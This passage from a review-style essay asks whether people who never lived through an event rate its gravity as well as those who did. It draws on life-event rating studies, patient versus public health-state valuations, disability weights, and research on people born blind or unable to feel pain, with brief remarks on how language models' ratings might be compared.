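People without an experience can also rate it higher than those closer to it. Wallace and colleagues added an item for being single and living alone. People who were married or in a long-term relationship rated the adjustment at 40.2 on average, and everyone else rated it at 34.6. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the groups only approximate who has had the experience, since some single people share a home and many married people once lived alone. People without an experience may rate it higher because they focus on what they would lose and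 overlook how people get used to living without it. Researchers have studied this possibility mostly with illness.

A third approach is to ask only people who had the experience. In the British cohort study behind *Adolescent over-general memory, life events and mental health outcomes*, teenagers aged about 16 and a half reported which of 20 events had happened to them since they were 12, and rated only those events from 1 (very pleasant) to 5 (very unpleasant). The 8.8 percent who had lost a close friend gave that loss an average of 4.8, and the researchers used that average as the event's weight. They didn't ask the other 91 percent how unpleasant they thought such a loss would be, so the study can't show how closely their ratings would have matched.

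### Ratings of war

Very few studies ask people who lived through a war and people who didn't to rate the gravity of the same events, and then compare their answers. The original scale has no item for war. Wallace and colleagues invited their raters to propose a missing event and rate it, and five people proposed war or conflict. Their ratings averaged 95, the highest average among the 25 kinds of event people suggested. On a scale that stops at 100, the published average and margin of error fit only one set of answers, four ratings of 100 and one of 75.

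Five volunteers are too few to support much of a conclusion, and there is no record of whether any of them had been in a war. People also propose an event because it seems serious to them. Twenty-six raters, many of whom had presumably lost a pet, proposed the death of a pet and gave it 72.3 on average, which would put it above divorce. If all 540 had rated it, the average might well have been lower, and the difference would have reflected who chose to propose it as well as who had lost a pet.

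The good agreement about retirement is weak evidence of similar agreement about war. Most young people know several retired people and have had a long holiday or left a school, so they can draw on others' accounts and on similar experiences of their own. Someone who grew up in a peaceful country may have neither for shelling or captivity. Wallace and colleagues advise further checks before anyone uses their weights with trauma survivors or people in severe poverty. They also suspect that people under great strain were less likely to take part in the survey, and that such people might have rated events like jail and foreclosure higher.

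### Panels that never meet the person

*Measuring life events*, by Dohrenwend, Link and colleagues, explains that a person's own rating of how bad an event was partly reflects that person's disposition. If depressed people describe the same events as worse than other people do, a study using their ratings will find a link between severe events and depression even if the events had nothing to do with the illness. Researchers therefore turn to outsiders, either judges who rate a list of events, as in Holmes and Rahe's work, or team members who rate a detailed account of what happened.

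The best-known method of rating detailed accounts is the Life Events and Difficulties Schedule, Brown and Harris's procedure for rating contextual threat. It is slow and expensive. *Acquisition of Rater Agreement for the Stressful Life Events Schedule* (James, Mathias and colleagues, 2013) reports that one person's interview, write-up and ratings can take more than 30 hours, and that new researchers begin with eight days of training. Neither the training nor the manual requires raters to have lived through the events they rate. The method depends on raters knowing a great deal about the circumstances and using the same standards.

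James and colleagues studied how quickly newcomers learn a shorter version. Three addiction researchers joined two experienced raters and spent a year rating 1,425 events from the lives of 132 adolescents, about half of them psychiatric inpatients. Each rater first scored an event alone, and the team then discussed it until they agreed. The raters' first scores for severity matched the team's final scores fairly well, with a kappa of 0.60 for deaths and 0.74 for crimes, though the difference between types of event could be due to chance. Agreement improved over the year. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each rater had a say in the final score. The raters agreed more closely on whether the adolescent had helped to cause the event, which takes less judgment.

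A panel can agree and still be wrong, so checking whether its ratings predict what happens to people afterwards gives better evidence. *The influence of life events on first and recurrent admissions* reports interviews with 51 people with bipolar disorder about events since the age of five. Raters who had not done the interviews scored each event's threat from 1 to 4, and the scores predicted when people went into hospital. In the best-fitting analysis, each additional point of threat raised the risk of admission by about 14 percent, and the effect of an event faded by a quarter each year.

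So the panel's scores captured something that mattered in these people's lives. But because the researchers added the scores together, someone with many mild events could have the same total as someone with a few terrible ones. Part of the predictive power may come from the number of events, which can be counted without judging their gravity.

### One event, rated from inside and outside

Rubin and Feeling (2013), in *Measuring the Severity of Negative and Traumatic Events*, provide the most direct evidence on whether outsiders agree with people who lived through an event. They asked students at Duke University in the United States to briefly describe the event from their lives that troubled them most. The events included break-ups, deaths, injuries, failures at school and sexual assaults. Other students rated each event's severity from the descriptions alone.

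The raters judged the severity of events in three different ways. In the first, they sorted the events into five groups of similar size, from those an average person would mind least to those they would most want to avoid. In the second, they scored each event on Holmes and Rahe's scale, going above 100 if it seemed worse than losing a spouse. In the third, they scored separate kinds of damage, such as physical, emotional and financial harm. Across 688 descriptions, the three methods correlated with one another at between 0.85 and 0.90. Raters using the same method also agreed closely. Outsiders evidently share a stable idea of severity that doesn't depend on how the researcher asks for it.

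In a second study, 328 students described an event and rated it themselves. Outsiders' ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.39 to 0.49, depending on the measure, accounting for 15 to 24 percent of the variation. Two expert readers' ratings had a similar correlation, 0.44, with people's own reports of post-traumatic stress.

Rubin and Feeling tried to keep the students from rating their own pain while the outsiders rated the event, a difference that could have explained the low figure. They asked the students how severe most people would consider the event if it happened to them. The students who had lived through the events and the outsiders were therefore both trying to judge the typical case, and they still often disagreed.

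Lack of experience is only one possible reason the outsiders' ratings differed from the students'. The outsiders had only a short description, while the students knew everything that had happened. Each student also rated a single event on a seven-point scale, and people use such scales differently. These differences lower the correlation for individual events but largely cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, which is probably one reason groups agree so well about widowhood or retirement in general. Rubin and Feeling also didn't ask which raters had been through something similar, so they can't say whether raters with that experience would have done better.

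Agreement was higher on a more factual question. Two raters with clinical experience judged whether each event had involved actual or threatened death, serious injury or a similar physical threat. Their answers correlated with the students' own at 0.61 in the second study. Outsiders seem to find it easier to identify the facts of an event from a short account than to judge its gravity.

The outsiders also tended to rate older events as somewhat more severe than recent ones, but the students did not. Perhaps a student who still names something from childhood as their most troubling event usually went through something serious, and the raters could tell from the description. The students may have rated those events lower than they would have at the time because the distress had faded. If so, part of the disagreement depends on when people rate an event, and the same person might rate it differently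 at different times.

The outsiders' ratings barely predicted symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though Rubin and Feeling had hoped they would. In the first two studies, their correlations with total symptoms ranged from −0.07 to 0.10. The students' own ratings had higher correlations, 0.29 and 0.39, but the students had filled in the symptom questionnaire first, so thinking about their symptoms may have raised their ratings of the event. This was the problem that worried Dohrenwend and colleagues. The outsiders may still have judged the events accurately, since how well people recover doesn't depend only on how bad the event was.

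If a language model's ratings of individual events correlated at 0.45 with those of the people who lived through them, the model would be doing about as well as the students who read the same descriptions, even though such a low correlation might suggest it had missed most of what mattered. For ratings averaged over whole categories of event, 0.45 would be a poor result.

### Does having been through it help people understand?

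Psychologists have tested whether people who have lived through a painful experience feel more empathy for others who suffer something similar. These experiments have mostly measured how observers feel about a suffering person, not how grave they think the person's situation is. *Do Histories of Painful Life Experiences Affect the Expression of Empathy* (Yaghoubi Jami, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes one experiment in which people listened to a conversation between a rape victim and her therapist. Listeners who had experienced abuse showed more empathy for her than those who had not.

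In their own experiment, Yaghoubi Jami and colleagues showed 33 students pictures of strangers. The pictures showed physical pain (such as an injection), grief (such as a man standing in a graveyard), or nothing painful. Eighteen students had lost someone close and still felt the loss strongly. The other 15 had not lost anyone, or had lost someone who meant little to them.

Bereaved and non-bereaved students rated pain in much the same pattern, highest for the grief pictures and lowest for the harmless ones. They differed in how well they said they could imagine being in the other person's position. Bereaved students found this easiest for the grieving strangers, while the others found it easier for the people who weren't suffering.

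The bereaved students felt that they understood grief better, but they did not respond differently to how much pain there was. This is consistent with the idea that people can judge how serious a loss is without knowing what it is like. But the experiment is too small to settle the matter, and each picture had a label, such as "psychological pain", that told everyone what they were looking at. The bereaved students also only said that they could imagine the situation, and nobody checked whether they understood the strangers better.

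In *Empathic concern and personal distress depend on situational but not dispositional factors*, Fabi, Weber and Leuthold (2019) expected people who had been through something similar to react more strongly to others' suffering. They had 58 students in Germany read about and look at pictures of strangers whose mother had just died, strangers with violent chest pain, and strangers in ordinary situations, and rate their own feelings after each set. The 45 who had lost a close relative reported less distress than the 13 who hadn't (2.49 against 3.08 on a scale from 1 to 8). They also reported slightly less compassion, but that difference could easily be chance.

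One group had only 13 people, so the difference in distress needs to be replicated. The averages also cover all the pictures, including those of chest pain and ordinary life, so the bereaved participants may have been calmer in general. But if the finding holds up, experience could distort judgments of gravity. Raters who judge how bad something is by how much it upsets them would give lower ratings once they had been through it and become harder to upset. Researchers could address this by asking the same people both how distressed they feel and how serious the loss is for the person who suffered it, but neither experiment did so.

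## How differently do healthy people and patients rate serious illness?

Few researchers have compared how people with and without the experience rate bereavement or war, but health economists have made such comparisons for illness for decades. A public health service with a limited budget has to weigh drugs for depression against hip replacements, so economists need a number for how bad each condition is to live with. They can ask patients or members of the public, most of whom have never had the condition. The choice of group can change which treatments the service pays for, so dozens of studies have put similar questions to both.

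### How the time trade-off works

The most common method is the time trade-off, which asks people how many years of life they would give up for full health. The interviewer varies the number of healthy years until a shorter healthy life and a longer life with the illness seem equally good. A woman might prefer nine healthy years to ten years with painful arthritis, prefer the ten years with arthritis to five healthy ones, and be undecided at seven. Arthritis then gets a value of 7/10, or 0.7, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. A higher value means a less grave illness. Ten years at 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, and a cure at the start would add three.

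*Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) used this method to compare 70 members of the public with 72 thyroid cancer survivors. Both groups valued ten descriptions of life with a small, slow-growing cancer, some with complications such as permanent nerve injury. The public gave lower values to all ten. After adjustment for age, sex and income, the difference was 0.044, which means the public would give up about five more months of a ten-year life than survivors would to avoid the cancer.

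The survivors had not lived through all ten situations, though. Most of those with hospital records had had their whole thyroid removed, so they probably knew only from the description what it was like to leave the cancer in place and monitor it. The study therefore compared people with closely related experience to people with none.

Economists also use two other methods. On a visual analogue scale, people mark how good a state of health is on a line. In the standard gamble, they choose between living with the illness and taking a treatment that will either restore full health or kill them at once. Someone who finds the two options equally good when the chance of success is 70 percent has given the illness a value of 0.7. Many people hate gambling with their lives and accept only a small risk of death, which pushes most values towards 1 and can hide differences between groups.

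### Two reviews with different answers

*Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) includes a meta-analysis by Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010), which statistically combined 40 estimates from 30 studies comparing patients with non-patients. The non-patients were mostly members of the public, but some were health professionals or people answering on a patient's behalf. Patients gave slightly higher values, with the two averages differing by 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen patient would give a higher value than a randomly chosen non-patient about 56 percent of the time.

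The size of the difference depended on the method:

| Method | Estimates | Patients' average value minus non-patients' |
|---|---|---|
| Time trade-off, all | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valued their own health | 3 | 0.24 |
| Time trade-off, both groups valued a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Visual analogue scale | 22 | 0.04 |
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (could be chance) |

Healthy people and patients differed by the equivalent of about two and a half months in ten years when both valued a written description by time trade-off, and by more than two years when patients valued their own health instead. The larger figure comes from only three estimates, and experience of illness may not explain all of it. A man with arthritis who values his own health thinks of his actual life, which may include good days and a helpful family, while a healthy person has only a few lines about joint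 pain to go on.

Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues (2006) had reached a different conclusion in *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*, which pooled 78 estimates from 33 articles. Patients' and the general population's ratings differed by 0.01 or less on average, whether patients valued their own health or a hypothetical description.

Peeters and Stiggelbout offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. They included ten newer studies, and they think Dolders and colleagues treated several results from the same study as independent, which can distort the statistics. But the two teams describe the review by Dolders and colleagues differently. Peeters and Stiggelbout say it contained 11 studies, three of which calculated the public's values indirectly with a formula from an earlier survey. In their summary, Dolders and colleagues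 say it contained 33 articles in which people gave their values directly, and they call the 78 estimates independent. It is therefore uncertain why the results diverge.

The two reviews' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. For written descriptions, one review found a difference of 0.02 by time trade-off and the other found none. The reviews conflict mainly over patients rating their own health, for which Peeters and Stiggelbout had few estimates.

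A small average difference can hide the public's errors about individual illnesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the public valued life in a wheelchair 0.1 too low and life with depression 0.1 too high, the average difference would be zero. Peeters and Stiggelbout combined results that varied far more than chance would explain. They left out studies of mental illness, so their finding that patients give higher values applies only to physical conditions.

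### Trouble walking and trouble with mood

Much of this research describes illness with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation* (Powell, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes the research team's own unpublished UK data on how such problems affect things like enjoyment, relationships and dignity. Members of the public expected problems with mobility and self-care to do more damage than patients reported, and expected anxiety and depression to do less.

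Larger published studies partly support this. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) describes a comparison by Mann and colleagues of 3,376 patients with 2,997 members of the public. The patients, who between them had eight conditions, rated their own health, while the public rated descriptions of health states. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public's, and problems with pain and mobility lowered them less. In large surveys in Sweden and China, where people valued their own current health, anxiety and depression had the greatest effect of the five dimensions, but in a German survey pain did.

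Powell and colleagues showed their results to 30 members of the UK public in six discussion groups. Participants said mental illness was harder to understand from outside because it is more hidden and people talk about it less. If they are right, outsiders misjudge depression partly because they hear too little from people who have had it. The questionnaire's wording doesn't help much, because participants interpreted it differently. One took "moderately anxious" to mean "very, very, very, very anxious", and another thought it meant not that anxious.

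But inexperience can't be the whole explanation. About a quarter of the participants reported at least slight anxiety or depression, while only two of the 30 reported any trouble walking. If that is typical, the public has more experience with anxiety and depression, which it underestimates, than with trouble walking, which it overestimates. Perhaps people who have been mildly anxious assume that severe anxiety is manageable too, as people who get ordinary headaches do about chronic ones. Few people have had even mild trouble walking, so they may imagine the worst when they think about being unable to walk.

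### Accepting harsh chemotherapy

Patients and healthy people differ much more about what they would endure for a chance of survival. In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) asked cancer patients, a matched control group without cancer, cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses whether they would find the benefits of chemotherapy worth its burdens. The median patient would accept a harsh treatment for a 1 percent chance of cure, while the median control wanted a 50 percent chance.

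This doesn't show that the healthy controls overestimated how bad chemotherapy is, because many of the patients had probably not yet had it when they first answered the questionnaire. Half of the patients answered it again three months after starting treatment. Although the patients had lived through a cancer diagnosis, they differed from the controls mainly in what refusing treatment would mean, since a patient might be giving up his last chance to live and a healthy person would lose nothing by turning down an imaginary treatment.

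The same attachment to life could raise patients' values in the time trade-off, however much they suffer. But patients also gave slightly higher ratings on the visual analogue scale, which doesn't ask them to give up any time, so a stronger wish to live can't explain the whole difference.

### Thirty-five words per illness

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury, also relies on the public's judgments. It gives each condition a disability weight from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A higher weight means a more serious condition, the reverse of the time trade-off scale.

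A panel of ten health experts set the first large collection of weights, for 483 conditions, in the 1996 version of the study. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, other researchers criticised the study for relying on so few people, and the latest weights draw on the judgments of more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries.

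Each person reads pairs of descriptions in everyday language and picks the healthier of the two. No description is longer than 35 words (*The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*). For the 2010 version, 14,710 people in five countries and another 16,328 online compared 220 states of health (*Burden of Depressive Disorders by Country, Sex, Age, and Year*).

These choices show which conditions people consider worse, but not how any of them compares with death. The surveys therefore also ask people to compare public health programmes. Suppose someone thinks preventing 2,000 cases of a lifelong illness does as much good as saving 1,000 people from death. That person is treating each case as half as bad as a death, which gives the illness a weight of 0.5.

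*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) found that people from very different countries gave similar answers, and concluded that judgments about health losses are broadly shared across cultures. However, no participant can have lived with more than a few of the 220 health states, so a farmer in Tanzania and an office worker in the United States may share a wrong idea of deafness.

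Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, found that details in the wording of a description could change the weights. Whether the survey presented a problem as temporary or permanent made almost no difference, however, and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.98. The survey asked who is healthier, and a person who is deaf for a week is about as unhealthy during that week as someone who is permanently deaf. Disability weights therefore measure how much health a person lacks at a given time. Gravity also depends on how long the problem lasts and what it does to the rest of the person's life, which is why going deaf for life is a much greater misfortune than going deaf for a week.

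### Why patients and the public disagree

One explanation is that patients adapt. A cyclist who loses the use of her legs may learn to use a wheelchair, take up a wheelchair sport and come to care about different things. A healthy person who reads "unable to walk" often imagines becoming paralysed and overlooks the years that follow. Brazier and colleagues describe this as valuing going blind instead of being blind. If healthy people fail to foresee adaptation, the value they give to life with an illness will be too low for someone who has been ill for years, though it may be about right for the first month.

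A related explanation is that healthy people pay too much attention to what illness takes away. A description of paralysis mentions walking and washing but leaves out the friends, music and job a person can still have. Patients rate a life that includes all of these. This could explain why the groups differ more when patients rate their own health than when both groups rate the same description. It also suggests that the error may come as much from the description as from the rater.

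Patients and healthy people may also read the same words differently. Brazier and colleagues cite a patient with a spinal cord injury who read "walking" in a question as "wheeling". That patient could report little difficulty walking, and a researcher would then compare the answer with a healthy person's rating of someone who can actually walk.

People who agree about what an illness is like may still use the rating scale differently. When illness changes a person's own standard, researchers call this *response shift*. A woman who used to rate her health 8 out of 10 may give it the same rating after years of heart disease because she now compares herself with other patients, not necessarily because she has found heart disease to be mild. The time trade-off avoids some of this problem because its answers are in years, but she still has to imagine full health, which she may not have had for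 a long time.

People who have not lived with either of two bad conditions can also miss how much they differ. *Whom should we ask* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020), a review of the arguments for each group's ratings, gives the example of paralysis of one side of the body, with and without loss of speech. A healthy person may consider both catastrophic and give them nearly the same value, but being able to talk makes an enormous difference to someone who is paralysed. Patients who have adapted to a serious illness may also give similar high values to states that differ in ways that matter to healthy people.

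Finally, illness may change what people care about. Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences*, looked for a way to distinguish this from the effect of knowing more about an illness. Someone with severe depression presumably knows more about depression, but has no obvious advantage in judging pain. If people with depression still rate pain differently from others, that suggests their preferences have changed.

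Elliott and Tsuchiya used data from 802 UK adults who chose between pairs of imaginary lives, such as a longer one with severe pain and a shorter one with slight trouble walking. People with severe anxiety or depression treated pain as worse than similar people without those problems did. The two groups did not differ in how they rated anxiety and depression, and people with severe pain did not rate pain differently from people without it.

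This is some evidence for changed preferences, but people with depression often also have pain, and the matching did not account for that, so their judgments of pain might reflect experience of it. However, people who reported severe pain gave it about the same weight as everyone else. The result also makes it harder to argue that experience always corrects a mistaken judgment, because here experience had no detectable effect on how people rated their own kind of problem.

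Patients who answer may also be coping better than those who don't. People whose illness has ruined their lives may be too unwell for an interview, or may not want one. Researchers would then underestimate how grave the illness is. Even if adaptation makes patients' high values accurate for the people who answered, this selection would make them misleading for patients in general.

### Predicting one's own recovery

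If healthy people simply lacked information about illness, living through it should correct their expectations. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, tested this with people who already had the experience. They used a German survey in which the same people rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 every year and, in many years, also predicted what it would be in five years. The questions were about life as a whole and didn't mention any particular event, so they didn't draw attention to a loss.

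Widowed people's satisfaction was 1.23 points below its earlier level in the first year after their spouse's death. Within about three years, the difference was close to zero. But in their first interview after the death, they predicted that they would still be 0.61 points below their earlier level in five years. Overall, they underestimated their future satisfaction by 0.63 points.

People who stayed widowed for at least five years made almost the same error, so finding a new partner does not explain it. They apparently did not foresee how much they would adapt, even though they had already begun to live with the loss.

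The evidence for disability is less clear. People who had recently become disabled underestimated their satisfaction five years later by 0.20 points, and those who were still disabled underestimated it by 0.40. The error was no longer statistically significant when Odermatt and Stutzer included only people with both a prediction and an outcome. Disabled people also did not fully return to their earlier satisfaction, so a healthy person would be wrong, too, to assume that everybody gets used to disability.

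People don't always overestimate how long they will suffer. Those who stayed unemployed for five years had, if anything, been too optimistic, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. *Happiness research* (2019), a summary of the later published version by the German science news service idw, adds that people who had separated from a partner predicted more or less correctly how satisfied they would be five years later.

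Having been through the same event before didn't clearly help either. People who had been unemployed before made slightly smaller errors than first-timers, but the difference could be chance. By contrast, Odermatt and Stutzer cite experiments by Ubel and colleagues in which asking people to think about adaptation reduced their errors about disability. So some people may already know that others adapt but not use that knowledge unless reminded.

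The German results depend on people using the 0-to-10 scale the same way before and after the event. If a widower now gives a 7 to a life he would once have called a 5, part of his apparent recovery is response shift. Life satisfaction also differs from gravity, since a man can be satisfied with his life five years after his wife's death and still consider her death the worst thing that ever happened to him. The study therefore doesn't show that people who rate widowhood as very grave are wrong.

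People who have lived through an event don't all have the same evidence about it. Someone widowed two months ago knows the shock but has to guess what the fifth year will be like, while someone widowed ten years ago knows how things turned out but may have forgotten how bad the first months were. A researcher who wants to know how grave the loss is over a lifetime needs ratings from both.

### Whose rating is the standard?

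The claim that the public overestimates the gravity of paralysis assumes that patients judge it correctly. Health economists disagree about this assumption. Helgesson and colleagues collected the arguments from 82 articles and found that many don't concern accuracy. For example, taxpayers fund the health service, so perhaps they should decide how to spend the money. That is a reason to give the public a say, but it doesn't show that people who haven't had kidney failure know what it is like.

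Helgesson and colleagues also set aside arguments about which ratings would benefit patients. Such benefits don't show which ratings are correct. If the public rates life with an illness at 0.7 and patients rate it at 0.9, a cure adds 0.3 QALYs per year of life by the public's rating and 0.1 by the patients'. A treatment that keeps people alive without curing them adds 0.7 per year by the public's rating and 0.9 by the patients'. Using patients' ratings instead of the public's therefore lowers the measured benefit of cures and raises that of keeping ill people alive.

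The main argument for using patients' ratings is that patients know what the illness is like. Healthy people have to rely on an incomplete description, and they usually underestimate how much people adapt to physical disability. Helgesson and colleagues therefore conclude that ratings based on experience are probably the most accurate, though they say new evidence could change that conclusion.

The best arguments for using the public's ratings concern what patients may no longer notice. A man who has had lung disease for twenty years may not remember what it was like to run upstairs, so he can't easily say how many years of life he would give up to do it again. In a time trade-off, he has to imagine full health and a healthy person has to imagine the illness. Brazier and colleagues suggest that the two tasks may be equally difficult.

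Patients may also deny how ill they are or lower their expectations. Some writers compare them to a slave whose contentment doesn't show that slavery is harmless. A patient who no longer misses the opportunities an illness removed may underestimate its gravity, but only if gravity includes those lost opportunities and not just how life feels to the person living it.

Both sides therefore appeal to adaptation. Treating all adaptation as error seems wrong. When a paralysed woman learns to travel alone and finds work she enjoys, her life has improved, and her higher rating reflects that. If she instead rates her life highly because she has given up hope of leaving the house, the rating may hide a loss. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a single number, but they could ask her what she does all day and what she would still like to do.

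Patients with physical illnesses tend to rate their condition as less bad than the public does, which makes a cure look less worthwhile. Most of the evidence is therefore against another objection, that patients might exaggerate their suffering to get more money for their treatment.

Patients are better placed than the public to judge how serious an illness is for the person who has it, because they have direct evidence about most of what matters. The public's advantage is largely limited to remembering full health and noticing lost opportunities. But patients' ratings also contain errors, so a healthy person or language model whose rating differs from theirs isn't necessarily wrong.

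In discussion groups run by Powell and colleagues, members of the public were surprised to learn that decisions about health spending rest on healthy people's guesses about illness, and most considered patients' answers more accurate. But some thought that patients might exaggerate or play down their problems, or that an illness such as psychosis could distort their answers. Several wanted to combine the two groups' ratings or give the public better information before asking for its ratings.

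NICE, which recommends which treatments the health service in England should fund, has long preferred the values that the public assigns to states of health, while the Swedish agency that decides on medicine subsidies prefers values from people who have the condition.

The UK's newest values for health states still come from the public. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) is based on 1,200 time trade-off interviews with a representative sample of adults, mostly by video call. Together, participants valued 102 health states, and the researchers excluded answers that participants flagged as ones they would reconsider. The new values give relatively more weight to anxiety or depression and to usual activities than the older UK values did.

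This change brings the public's values closer to what patients have reported about anxiety and depression. The public may have learned more about mental illness, or more participants may have had it themselves. But the new questionnaire has five levels of severity for each problem instead of three, and the interview method has changed, so the shift doesn't necessarily mean that the public has become better at judging depression.

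## Do people who lack a whole kind of experience, such as sight or pain, still judge it well?

People who never lived through an event usually have related experience, so good ratings from them can't show whether testimony alone would be enough. People who have lacked a whole kind of experience since birth are a stricter comparison group. Someone born blind can learn by touch that a cat is smaller than a dog, but no other sense detects colour, so everything they know about it comes from what other people say and from reasoning. Researchers can't study grief this way, because hardly anyone reaches adulthood without losing something. But by studying people who are born blind or unable to feel pain, they can see how much people learn from testimony when they have little or no related experience.

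### Colours known only by name

Blind children use words like "look", "see" and "green" appropriately from an early age. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) cites work by Campbell and colleagues suggesting that the language blind children hear does not differ systematically from what sighted children hear. Still, a child can correctly call grass green without knowing that green is more like blue than like red.

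Shepard and Cooper tested this second kind of knowledge in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). They had people rank every pair of nine colour names by similarity, then used a statistical method, multidimensional scaling, to turn the rankings into a map with similar colours close together. The rankings of people with normal vision produced the colour circle, which runs from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet and back to red.

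Colour-blind people produced the same circle when they ranked the colour names. When they ranked the colours themselves, they judged red and green to be much more alike. They had apparently learned from other people about a difference they couldn't see.

The totally blind participants all fell outside the range of people with normal vision, though some overlapped with the colour-blind. One participant, who could see only light and dark because of a rare condition, came fairly close to normal. That fits Lee's view that a professor who sees only in grey would understand scarlet better than one who has never seen anything, but it is a single case.

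Shepard and Cooper had only six totally blind participants, whose answers produced little more than a cluster of warm colours and a cluster of cool ones. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, had seen these results long before they were published and ran a similar test with 16 students who had been blind since early infancy. Their answers produced a circle of colours, although they swapped gold with yellow and purple with violet.

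The blind students differed from one another much more than the sighted students did. The sighted group's map accounted for 79 percent of the variation in its members' rankings, while the blind group's map accounted for only 44 percent. One blind student's rankings fitted the circle nearly as well as those of the best sighted student, and another's fitted it almost not at all.

Ten of the 16 blind students said they had neither used nor thought of the order of the rainbow, and their circle was no worse than that of the five who had. This suggests that the students were not just repeating a convention. Most said they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress. But they were college students with above-average verbal intelligence, so they may have been unusually good at learning from talk.

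Later studies also found good agreement on average between blind and sighted people, with more variation among blind people. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies, including one by Saysani and colleagues (2018), showing that blind and sighted adults have similar ideas of which colours are alike. *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Saysani's team in which blind people categorised colours much less consistently than sighted people, apparently depending on their experience with colour words. In *How the Blind Hear Colour* (Saysani, 2019), people born blind matched musical tones to colour names much as sighted people did, but didn't distinguish red from green.

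A group of people who lack an experience can be right on average even when many of its members are wrong. A model that does worse than the group's average may still do better than most people in the group, so researchers need to say whether they are comparing the model with the average or with individuals.

### Elephants with fur

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) studied how people born blind learn what things look like. They asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort 30 animals, named on cards, by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The table shows how strongly the sortings correlated.

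| Sorting by | Blind group with sighted group | A sighted person with the sighted group | A blind person with the sighted group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 |

Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour. If blind people mainly memorised descriptions, they should know most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to describe. Sighted participants labelled their colour groups in a word or two, and mostly with the same words, while their descriptions of shape were long and inconsistent.

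Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not what colour it is. When asked which two of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe are most alike in shape, most blind participants chose the parrot and the ostrich because both are birds, while most sighted participants chose the ostrich and the giraffe.

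The mistakes fit this explanation. Thirty percent of the blind participants said that elephants have fur and half said that hippos do, as one would expect of land mammals. More than half said that sharks have scales, as one would expect of fish. That answer was correct, but most sighted participants said that sharks have skin, because the scales are too fine to see easily. People with direct experience can agree with one another and still miss something that a person without it works out.

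People who never lived through an event may judge its gravity in a similar way. They know that bereavements and disabling illnesses are grave, but they may miss large differences between two cases of the same kind, like the healthy people who rate paralysis nearly the same with and without loss of speech. This would help explain why the students in Rubin and Feeling's study had trouble rating one person's misfortune from a short description, while people with and without an experience often agree about whole types of event.

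People can learn some visual knowledge almost fully through language. Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, reanalysed earlier data in which people rated how similar verbs are in meaning. For verbs of light, such as "twinkle" and "glow", the ratings of people born blind had a correlation of 0.93 with those of a separate group of sighted people, compared with 0.91 for the main sighted group. The blind participants therefore agreed with sighted people about as closely as sighted people agreed with each other. The blind and main sighted groups did differ elsewhere; for instance, blind people gave verbs of motion more social and mental meaning.

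### Judging pain without having felt it

Pain is a closer parallel to gravity than colour is, because pain is usually bad for the person who feels it. A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain and feel little or no pain when injured. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger and colleagues compared how these patients and people with ordinary sensitivity judge other people's pain.

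When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients' ratings did not differ from the control group's. The patients were about as ready as the control group to infer pain from facial expressions. But when they watched video clips of painful events in which nobody visibly or audibly reacted, their ratings were significantly lower and more varied, and they found the clips less upsetting.

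The patients' success with described situations is encouraging for language models, which also judge from descriptions. But the condition is rare, so studies of it are small and can miss a moderate difference. The patients may also have relied on remembering what people usually say. Someone who hears that a man trapped his fingers in a car door can recall that people usually call this agony. A silent clip gives less to recall, so the viewer has to judge the pain from the event itself.

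A widow's own account usually tells the reader how she reacted, but Brown and Harris's method removes all mention of feelings and leaves only the circumstances. Researchers could give the same accounts, with and without the reactions, to a model and to people who never lived through such an event. If removing the reactions lowered the model's ratings much more than the people's, the model would be relying on being told how bad the event was.

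The patients who judged pain best may have used other feelings to make up for not feeling pain themselves. Judgments of the faces and clips were strongly related to emotional empathy among the patients, but not in the control group. In a brain-imaging study that Danziger and colleagues published in 2009, described in The Psychologist, more empathic patients showed more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The researchers suggested that this emotional perspective-taking compensated for being unable to simulate how pain feels. A patient who has never felt a burn has still been frightened and unhappy, and can use that to understand someone who is burned.

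### Models on the same questions

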